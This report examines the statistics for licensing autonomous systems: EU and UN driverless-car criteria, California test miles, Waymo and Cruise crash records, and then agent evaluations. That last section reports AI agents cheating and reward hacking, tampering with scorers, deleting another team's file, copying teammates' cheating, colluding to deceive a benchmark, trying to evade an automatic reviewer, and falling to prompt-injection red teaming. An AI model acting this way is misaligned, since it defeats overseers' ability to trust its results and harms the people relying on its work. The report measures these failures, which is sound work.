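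The European Commission suggests an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation for market introduction, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure or method if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk compared with those kinds of transport.

Demonstrating the figure directly with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death (3 ÷ 10^−7). A thousand vehicles driving day and night would need 3.4 years. At an average of 25 miles an hour, they would cover about 750 million miles, nearly three times the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for the US death rate.

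Because the criterion counts hours rather than miles, it is stricter per mile for faster vehicles. A shuttle averaging 10 miles an hour covers 100 million miles in 10 million hours, so the criterion allows it roughly the death rate of American drivers. A truck averaging 60 miles an hour is allowed only one death per 600 million miles.

Instead of waiting for deaths, a manufacturer can divide the target among scenario categories. For each category, it multiplies three quantities and then adds up the results:

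deaths per hour = Σ (encounters per hour × chance of a crash per encounter × chance that the crash is fatal)

Suppose the manufacturer allots a tenth of the target to crashes caused by other cars cutting in, which allows one death per 100 million hours. If its car meets one cut-in an hour and one in 100 of the resulting crashes is fatal, the car may crash in at most one cut-in per million. About three million simulated cut-ins without a crash would support that, provided they vary as real ones do. If each cut-in lasts ten seconds, 1,000 computers simulating them in real time would finish in a little over eight hours.

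The calculation replaces an impossible road test with one night of computing, but it adds assumptions. If one crash in 20 is fatal instead of one in 100, the same crash-free result supports only an upper limit on the death rate that is five times as high. The result still depends on an accurate simulator and a complete list of situations.

Testers select some scenarios because they are especially dangerous and others because learner drivers traditionally practise them, regardless of how often they occur. The French transport ministry's directorate DGITM (2023) asks how such a small selection can fit with a risk target that counts all events. The formula above partly resolves this by weighting each kind of situation by how often it arises.

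### What the UN rules require on coverage

The UN rules consist of a Global Technical Regulation and Regulation No. 185, which have largely the same content. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, reproduces several paragraphs of Regulation No. 185 in its article *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The manufacturer must document how it identifies and generates scenarios, using recorded data, expert knowledge and random variation. It must also explain how it selects scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable situations, including ones in which the car must abandon the trip and stop safely. The safety case must state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage".

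None of these paragraphs sets a coverage target, a number of scenarios or a minimum distance. The manufacturer proposes its own figures, and the assessor decides whether the resulting coverage is reasonable. Sidley likewise notes that the draft Global Technical Regulation has no quantitative performance requirements. The draft does contain absolute requirements, such as that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision". Testing cannot prove that a car will never cause a collision, so in practice the assessor has to decide what collision rate is acceptable.

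The paragraphs of the regulation that Foretellix quotes include real-world tests alongside simulation and track tests, and they require the assessor to check that the combined coverage is sufficient to support the safety case. Foretellix's conclusion that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence" goes further than those paragraphs do. An assessor could learn little about coverage from mileage with no account of what happened along the way, but failure-free mileage still supports an upper bound on the failure rate.

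Combining coverage from simulations and road tests can hide how weak some of the evidence is. Suppose a manufacturer lists 100 scenario categories. Its simulations cover 95 of them and its road tests cover 40, of which 38 are also covered in simulation. Combined coverage is 97%, but 57 categories are tested only in simulation. The assessor needs to know which ones, and whether there is evidence that the simulator is realistic for them.

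Regulators have also been drafting guidance on how to apply the rules. Under one proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), assessors could judge coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills tested, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. According to a footnote, none of these is enough by itself.

Another proposal of the same date, 30 April 2026, removed references to statistical methods for judging sample size. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) shows that the deletion affects only the guidance on one paragraph about choosing scenarios. In the revised guidance, "sufficient" refers to the scope of testing for the fallback response, which is what the car does when it cannot continue. The proposal still encourages manufacturers to justify the total number of scenarios they choose, and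 it does not prevent them from using statistics to do so.

Automated driving has to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. This overall standard is also imprecise, because a manufacturer that wants to express it as a number first has to estimate how often competent drivers crash. Ordinary crash statistics include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car that only matches the average crash rate may not meet the standard.

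### The legal status of the UN rules

The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, voted for both texts on 24 June 2026, and many news reports described them as adopted. But the texts belong to different treaties, and neither was binding on manufacturers everywhere by early December 2026.

The Global Technical Regulation, now No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says in its notice *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that a WP.29 vote formally establishes such a regulation. Each country is then expected to begin incorporating all or part of it into national law, and a country that decides it cannot must tell WP.29 why. The vote therefore does not change US law, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations.

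Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise approvals granted under the same UN regulation. It was still legally a draft in early December. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July opened a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. It will not bind countries that have objected or given notice that they do not intend to apply it from that date. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in roughly a month, which does not match this procedure. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) correctly gave January 2027.

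The EU will probably add Regulation No. 185 to its own approval system, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Countries can also set stricter or more specific rules than those in the UN texts. China's representative told a UN working party in January that China's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

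### What California's test miles show

The United States had no comparable federal regulation when the UN rules were drafted, and California sets its own conditions for driverless cars. Unlike the UN rules, these include a minimum test distance. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the current version on 28 April. A manufacturer must test first with a safety driver in the vehicle and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case.

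A fleet of ten cars averaging 25 miles an hour can cover 50,000 miles in a little over eight days of continuous driving. That is less than a five-thousandth of the distance Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths requires, so driving it provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

Injury crashes are more common. One benchmark for comparing driverless fleets with people puts human drivers at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car with that rate would have an average of 0.19 injury crashes in 50,000 miles (50,000 × 3.77 ÷ 1,000,000). If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, its chance of having none is e^(−0.19), or 83%. The same calculation for safer and more dangerous vehicles gives:

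| Injury-crash rate | Chance of none in 50,000 miles | Chance of none in 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the human rate | 98% | 83% |
| Same as the human rate | 83% | 15% |
| Twice the human rate | 69% | 2.3% |
| Five times the human rate | 39% | 0.008% |
| Ten times the human rate | 15% | Below 0.001% |

A car ten times as dangerous as a human driver has about a one-in-seven chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. If an assessor initially thought the car was equally likely to match human drivers or to be ten times as dangerous, that clean record would make the assessor about 85% confident that it matches them. This is useful evidence, but it leaves about a 15% chance that the car is ten times as dangerous.

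Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash supports an upper bound of 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times the human benchmark. The manufacturer would need about 795,000 such miles to bring the bound down to the benchmark. The 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles support a bound of six per million. Heavy trucks would need their own human benchmark, since they drive on different roads and do more damage when they crash.

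These calculations assume no injury crashes, but the DMV's announcement gives only a required distance and no maximum number of crashes. They also apply best to the driverless phase. A safety driver may prevent crashes that the car would have caused, so a clean record with a driver present reflects the car and driver together. To assess the car alone, the manufacturer has to estimate what would have happened without each intervention. Changing the software between phases would weaken the evidence further.

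The minimum distance is more useful for identifying very poor systems. If the version of Autoware that Liu and colleagues tested crashed as often on the road as in their simulator, once every 332 miles, it would crash about 150 times in 50,000 miles.

The miles can also show how often less serious events happen. The California DMV now requires data on hard braking, system failures and vehicles that become stuck. A car that brakes hard once every 500 miles will do so about 100 times in 50,000 miles, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. To use that rate as evidence about injuries, the manufacturer would have to show in its safety case how hard braking relates to crashes, since a cautious car may brake hard often and still hurt fewer people.

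## What the crash records of driverless fleets show

Once cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, their crash record shows whether the testing before approval gave the right answer. By far the largest public record belongs to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

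| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |

Waymo publishes the rates and the percentage differences, and the counts can be calculated from them. The counts include every crash of that kind in which a Waymo, moving or stopped, and another road user made contact, whoever was at fault.

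### How Waymo builds the comparison

The human benchmark is based on police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo then weights each part of a county by how much its cars drive there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

People don't report every crash to the police, but Waymo has to report even minor ones to NHTSA. Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human benchmark for injury crashes by about 47% (1 ÷ 0.68). It doesn't adjust the benchmarks for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

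The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is a crash for each of them. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the 1.9 figure would make its cars look almost twice as bad, relative to human drivers, as they are.

Waymo's fleet had three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo calculates the 95% interval around its own crash rate with the exact Poisson method, which treats crashes as independent events at a constant rate. The lower end is the rate at which three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The resulting range is 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles, and even the upper end is less than a sixth of the benchmark.

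The interval for the percentage difference uses Waymo's share of all crashes, human and driverless together. If Waymo drove a thousandth of the miles and crashed as often as people do, it would have about a thousandth of the crashes. The method finds the range of shares that fits the actual count and converts both ends into a ratio of crash rates. Both intervals allow only for chance, and not, for example, for the possibility that the 32% is wrong for San Francisco.

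### When each claim became testable

The zero-failure formula gives the crash-free distance a fleet needs to show that it beats each benchmark. For deaths, one benchmark comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. It reports 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in four of Waymo's areas.

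| Claim | Human benchmark, per million miles | Crash-free miles needed | When Waymo's total passed that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 2022 |
| Fewer serious-injury crashes | 0.21 | 14 million | 2024 |
| Fewer fatal crashes | 0.022 | 136 million | Between June 2025 and March 2026 |

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles is about twice the one in the last row because they used the national death rate, which includes freeway driving, and counted deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. These distances are minimums, and Waymo, with three serious crashes, needed 37 million miles to support the serious-injury claim.

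Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its driverless miles could not support the claim about injuries until about two years later, or the claim about serious injuries until about four years later, so Waymo had to base its decision to launch on other evidence.

The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. It was the first study of a driverless fleet to reach statistical conclusions about serious injuries and airbag crashes. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent than among human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

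### Fatal crashes

At least two fatal crashes had involved Waymo's driverless fleet by June 2026. In January 2025, a Waymo was in a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco. The federal report, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists the Waymo's speed as 0 mph. In September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was slowing to turn right when a motorcycle hit it from behind and the rider fell into the road. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that the crash was fatal.

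Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths, but its figures limit how many more there could have been. It reports three crashes with serious injury or death, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, whose metropolitan area includes Tempe. There could therefore have been at most one more fatal crash, not counting any on freeways, in other cities, or for which Waymo still lacks the police report.

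At the fatal-crash rate that Teoh and colleagues report for human drivers, people would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were the same, it would have two or fewer over that distance about 6% of the time and three or fewer about 15% of the time. The record therefore suggests that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers are, but the evidence falls just short of 95% confidence. Waymo also says it has not yet driven far enough to tell whether its death rate differs from the human one.

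With exactly two fatal crashes, the claim would reach 95% confidence at about 286 million miles. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), so it would have reached that mileage within a month. But stopping at the first monthly check it passes would make a false pass more likely, and later crashes may change the count. In July a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, swerved and then hit a Waymo. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reported that the pedestrian was critically injured.

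The Waymo was stationary or slowing in both fatal crashes. An assessor who excluded these crashes for that reason would also have to exclude human drivers who were merely hit by somebody else, and the benchmark doesn't identify those drivers.

### Objections to the comparison

Most of this evidence comes from the company or its partners, and Quartz reports calls for more independent studies. In an independent study by IIHS, Teoh and two colleagues began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies. They removed duplicates, leaving 977 incidents, then excluded those that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human at the wheel, leaving 736. The three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved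 driverless Waymos.

Over 50 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The evidence still depends partly on the company, since Waymo reports both the crashes and the miles.

The results depend more on the benchmark than on who did the analysis. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Theirs covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and makes no correction for unreported crashes, while Waymo's gives most weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Even in the least favourable combination, which compares Waymo's own count of every reported injury with the IIHS benchmark for all areas, Waymo's rate is 55% lower (0.67 against 1.49). Waymo has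 fewer injury crashes under either benchmark, but the 82% figure depends on Waymo's.

Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with attentive, sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles those drivers travel. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 18% of the average, so careful drivers would do better on this measure only if their rate were even lower.

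Driverless cars also often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos had nobody inside. This explains part of the reduction in injuries, but probably not most of it. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them off also fell by 82%.

Quartz also reports the criticism that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The benchmark covers similar streets, so the comparison is fair for the places where the cars have driven. The comparison doesn't provide a failure rate for freeways or snow, and the results vary even between cities. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles.

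The cars can also ask remote staff for advice in confusing situations. The crash record therefore comes from cars that had remote help available, and a licence based on it should require that help to continue. If Waymo halved the number of remote staff, the crash rate might not stay the same.

Finally, Waymo has changed its software and vehicles during the count, so the overall rate doesn't describe any single version. Using only recent miles reduces this problem. The fleet drove about 50 million miles from the end of March to the end of June 2026, and the published figures imply a cumulative total of three serious crashes at both dates, so none in between. That supports an upper bound of about 0.06 serious crashes per million miles for the quarter, less than a third of the benchmark.

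That quarter's count of zero serious crashes may still rise. In June an SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo counts such a crash as serious only after a police report confirms the severity. With one serious crash, the bound for the quarter would be about 0.09, still under half the benchmark. The fleet now covers 14 million miles in less than four weeks, so Waymo could compare a new version's rate of serious crashes with the human rate within a month, but only by using that version on public roads.

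### Inferring severe crashes from minor ones

A smaller company cannot wait for 14 million miles, let alone 136 million. It might instead count minor crashes or near misses, which happen much more often, and multiply:

severe crashes per mile = minor events per mile × share of such events that turn out severe

The share of injury crashes that are serious among human drivers may not hold for Waymo's cars. In Waymo's benchmark, about one human injury crash in 18 causes a serious injury or death (0.21 ÷ 3.77). At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. If the true average were ten, a count of three or fewer would occur only about 1% of the time.

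The proportion of human drivers' crashes that are fatal doesn't fit Waymo's cars because they have a different mix of crashes. Nearly half of their injury crashes (88 of 183) were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Such collisions are seldom fatal, making up 34% of human crashes on urban roads with limits of up to 45 mph but 5% of fatal ones, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). Crashes in which a vehicle strikes a pedestrian or cyclist make up 2% of the total and 33% of the fatal ones. A better estimate would treat each type of crash separately.

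Here the error was on the safe side. It would be on the dangerous side for a car that avoids nearly all minor collisions but, once in 50 million miles, fails to see a stopped truck and hits it at full speed. Counting near misses would not help, because a car that doesn't see the truck doesn't brake hard or swerve when it narrowly misses one. Minor events predict severe ones only when both begin the same way and their outcomes differ because of luck or timing.

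Waymo has also studied deaths by reconstructing fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is direct evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that people cause, but it cannot include fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

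### What safety drivers prevented

Schwall and colleagues report that before the Phoenix launch, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with a safety driver in 2019 and only 65,000 miles without one up to September 2020. Whenever a safety driver took over, Waymo simulated what the car and other road users would have done otherwise. According to these simulations, more than 99.9% of the takeovers made no difference to whether there was a collision.

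The paper lists 47 contacts with vehicles or people, and 29 of them (62%) have a simulated outcome because a safety driver had intervened. Safety drivers prevented 27 of the contacts (57%) and made the other two milder, although the 62% figure is sometimes given as the share they prevented. Of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag, five were simulated.

If a safety driver prevents 62% of the crashes a test is meant to count, the car's own crash rate is about 2.6 times the rate recorded in the test. A manufacturer that wanted to show a human-level rate of injury crashes from supervised miles alone would then need about 2.1 million miles without an injury crash, instead of 795,000. The factor will differ between cars and drivers, so each manufacturer would have to estimate its own. The factor also rests on simulation, and Schwall and colleagues call such results informative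 but not definitive. Safety drivers don't prevent every crash, either. One was at the wheel in 2018 when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, according to NBC Bay Area.

The eight airbag-level contacts in about 6.2 million miles of road tests amount to 1.3 per million miles, with an upper bound of 2.3. Waymo's current human benchmark for Phoenix is almost the same, at 1.32, so on this measure the tests did not show that the car was better than a human driver. Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix have since had a rate of 0.30. The comparison is rough because the areas and software differ, but the cars did much better in service than the road tests alone gave reason to expect. Either the software improved after 2019 or the simulated outcomes were too pessimistic.

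### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, which General Motors owned, also ran driverless taxis on the basis of favourable early figures. After its first million driverless miles, it published a comparison with more than 5.6 million miles by human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. The human benchmark was one crash per 15,414 miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) argues that some choices behind this benchmark made human drivers look worse than they were. For instance, the researchers who produced it were confident of a crash rate for a small part of the city, but applied a higher rate to the whole city.

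Even with a perfect benchmark, a million miles of driving could show little about the risk of serious injury. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car as safe as a human driver would have no such crash in that distance about two times in three, and a car five times as dangerous would still have none about one time in seven.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible response to most minor collisions, and a fleet could drive millions of miles without encountering a case where it is the worst response. A scenario test that ended at impact would also have missed the fault.

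The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company stopped all its driverless operations. Cruise had also failed to report the crash fully to NHTSA, which led to a consent order in 2024. Incomplete reporting matters to anyone who grants licences based on operating records, because the regulator learns of most crashes from the company that had them.

Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. They could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published the mileage they needed. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies are still not federally required to report their miles, and that only Waymo does so voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month and location,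 with supervised and driverless miles listed separately.

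## What current tests of AI agents can support

Software agents have no record comparable to Waymo's, which counts both crashes and miles. The closest is a collection of 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, drawn from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the reports and rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports show how agents fail, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. A licensing body has to rely on tests for that rate.

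### How testers score an agent

A tester writes a set of scenarios, runs the agent several times on each because its behaviour varies between runs, and scores every run with a grader. The grader may be a program that checks a condition, such as whether a payment reached the right account, or another language model that reads the record of the agent's actions.

Some scenarios tempt the agent to take shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that require several tool calls and offer shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the scoring function.

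The same runs can produce very different scores, depending on whether the score is the average success rate or how often an agent succeeds on every run of a task. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time on each of ten tasks, while agent B always succeeds on nine of them and never on the tenth. Both average 90%. But if each task is run eight times, agent A has only a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding on all eight runs of a given task, while agent B does so on nine of the ten tasks. A company could license agent B for those nine tasks and leave the tenth to a clerk, but someone would need to check all of agent A's work.

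Neither score distinguishes failing to pay a valid invoice from paying a fraudster, so the tester has to count harmful acts separately. That count means little without the success rate, because an agent that refuses every task commits no harmful acts.

Rabanser and colleagues use twelve measures of reliability, covering whether an agent is consistent between runs, copes with disturbances, fails predictably and avoids severe errors. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. A company therefore can't assume that a new model with a higher average score is much safer to run unsupervised.

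A high success rate can even include runs in which the agent behaved harmfully. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs, one for each combination. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. The strictest warnings reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. A measured rate therefore applies only to the instructions used in the test, and a customer who rewrites them may get a different rate.

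### Why 2,500 runs can be worth only 50

Suppose the invoice company writes 25 scenarios and runs each one 100 times without a harmful act. If the 2,500 runs were independent trials, they would support an upper bound of 0.12% on the failure rate. But the company wants to know the failure rate across all its invoices, and 100 runs of one scenario are mostly evidence about that scenario.

Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank. It missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A tester could run that agent 100 times on a name without accents and get 100 correct results without detecting the fault.

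The standard correction is

effective number of trials = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. The rest comes from the agent's inconsistency on the same task, as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains. If every scenario is equally likely to go wrong, ρ is 0. If the agent always fails some scenarios and never fails the others, ρ is 1.

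At ρ = 0.5, the company's test is worth 2,500/(1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 50 independent trials. Running each scenario 1,000 times would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ, which is also 50 here. Writing more scenarios helps much more:

| 2,500 runs divided into | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 scenarios, 100 runs each | 229 | 50 | 28 |
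| 250 scenarios, 10 runs each | 1,316 | 455 | 275 |
| 2,500 scenarios, 1 run each | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Measured values of ρ vary widely. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in a memory store that an agent writes for itself, made ten runs on each of 36 facts and found a ρ of 0.077, so its 360 runs were equivalent to about 213 independent runs. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether models can recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, with an average of about 45 questions drawn from each rule. Its ρ was about 0.9, so the whole benchmark was equivalent to only about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error for a model that answers 75% correctly from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to separate the three leading models.

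If no run fails, the company can't measure ρ at all, because every result is the same. It has to assume a value, and the formula is only approximate for this purpose. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which each scenario has its own failure rate. For the company's clean test, the upper bounds are:

| Assumption | Upper bound (95%) |
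|---|---|
| All 2,500 runs are independent | 0.12% |
| ρ = 0.5, beta-binomial model | 2.3% |
| ρ = 0.5, treated as 50 independent trials | 5.9% |
| Each scenario always fails or never fails | 11% |

The 0.12% bound holds only for the average failure rate on those 25 scenarios. The other bounds also apply to new invoices, provided the 25 scenarios are a random sample of the company's work.

### When a test is inconclusive

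*AgentAssay* proposes a third verdict, besides pass and fail, for tests that are too small to support either. The tester calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate on a scenario. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

In the paper's example, the required success rate is 85%, and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. That is 90%, but the result is inconclusive because the confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. With 90 successes in 100 runs, the result is still inconclusive because the lower end is about 83%. With 180 in 200, the lower end just exceeds 85% and the agent passes. As with a zero-failure test, the tester has to choose the number of runs in advance.

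An agent that fails 15% of the time is far from ready for unsupervised payments. Under the same rule, an agent that never fails would need about 3,840 runs to pass at a required rate of 99.9%. *AgentAssay* estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so testing one scenario to that standard would cost roughly $19,000 to $58,000. However, its own 7,605 experimental runs cost $227, or about three cents each. Running the agent is therefore inexpensive for short tasks on cheap models, and the company may find it harder to write enough different scenarios.

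### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a comparison of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 software environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, at 62.8%.

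This is good evidence for comparing models, because every model faced the same scenarios and a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Smaller gaps are less certain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, with its own margin of error, so the order of those two could be wrong.

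The scenarios are situations in which an agent can cheat, and each counts equally however common it is in practice, so none of the scores is a failure rate for real use. Suppose an agent cheats in 0.8% of such situations and never otherwise. It would cheat in 8 of every 100,000 real tasks if one task in 100 offered the opportunity, and in 800 if every task did. These figures also assume that the agent behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

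An agent's behaviour may also depend on the agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if the record showed that the teammate's work had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's work, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

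A company that runs its agents in teams has to test them in teams. Testing a network of 256 agents that copy one another is closer to running one trial than 256. Faisal describes a real case from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer.

A low cheating rate also doesn't mean an agent resists attack. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The invoice company might care more about that score, because it takes e-mail from strangers. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

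### What a published zero supports

Developers sometimes report that a harmful behaviour never occurred in their tests. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained not to scheme (secretly pursue aims its developers did not intend). They comment that observing no failures does not establish a failure rate of zero. If the runs were independent, the result supports, at best, an upper bound of 0.11% on the misgrading rate, or about 1,070 failures per million runs.

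OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra tried to get around an automatic reviewer in 0.0% of samples, and states that there were no attempts at all. Even so, this result can't be converted into an upper bound on the true rate of attempts without the number of samples. When a developer publishes only the rounded percentage, readers also can't tell whether there were any failures, because 0.0% could mean 49 failures in 100,000 runs.

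Even a published sample size can be ambiguous. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a model card in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a failure, which supports a failure rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the developer sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of them were failures. The observed failure rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one bad response, to 1.2%, if all their responses were bad. A licensing body would need to know how many responses failed, because users receive individual responses.

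### Searching for failures and counting them

Red teaming is a deliberate search for ways to make a system fail. In a competition that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK government's AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, and succeeded 62,000 times. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that attackers on Gray Swan's platform broke all 50 agents they tried, with about one violation every 25 chats.

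In Gray Swan's competition of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages attacking 50 AI agents, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. All 50 agents broke at least once, so each one can fail. The 2.8% success rate, however, depends on the attackers as much as on the agents. Participants sent about 1,260 messages each on average. If everyone had sent that many and each message had had an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically all participants would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 did, about a quarter, so participants must have differed greatly in skill or persistence. An ordinary customer would cause failures at a rate far below 2.8%, and a professional thief might cause them at a higher rate.

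These figures are still useful for comparing models under the same attack. In that competition, attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the best model and 11.4% against the worst. But even at 0.3%, a persistent attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts. Zou reports that 15% to 50% of attacks carry over to other models, so attackers can also reuse the ones that work.

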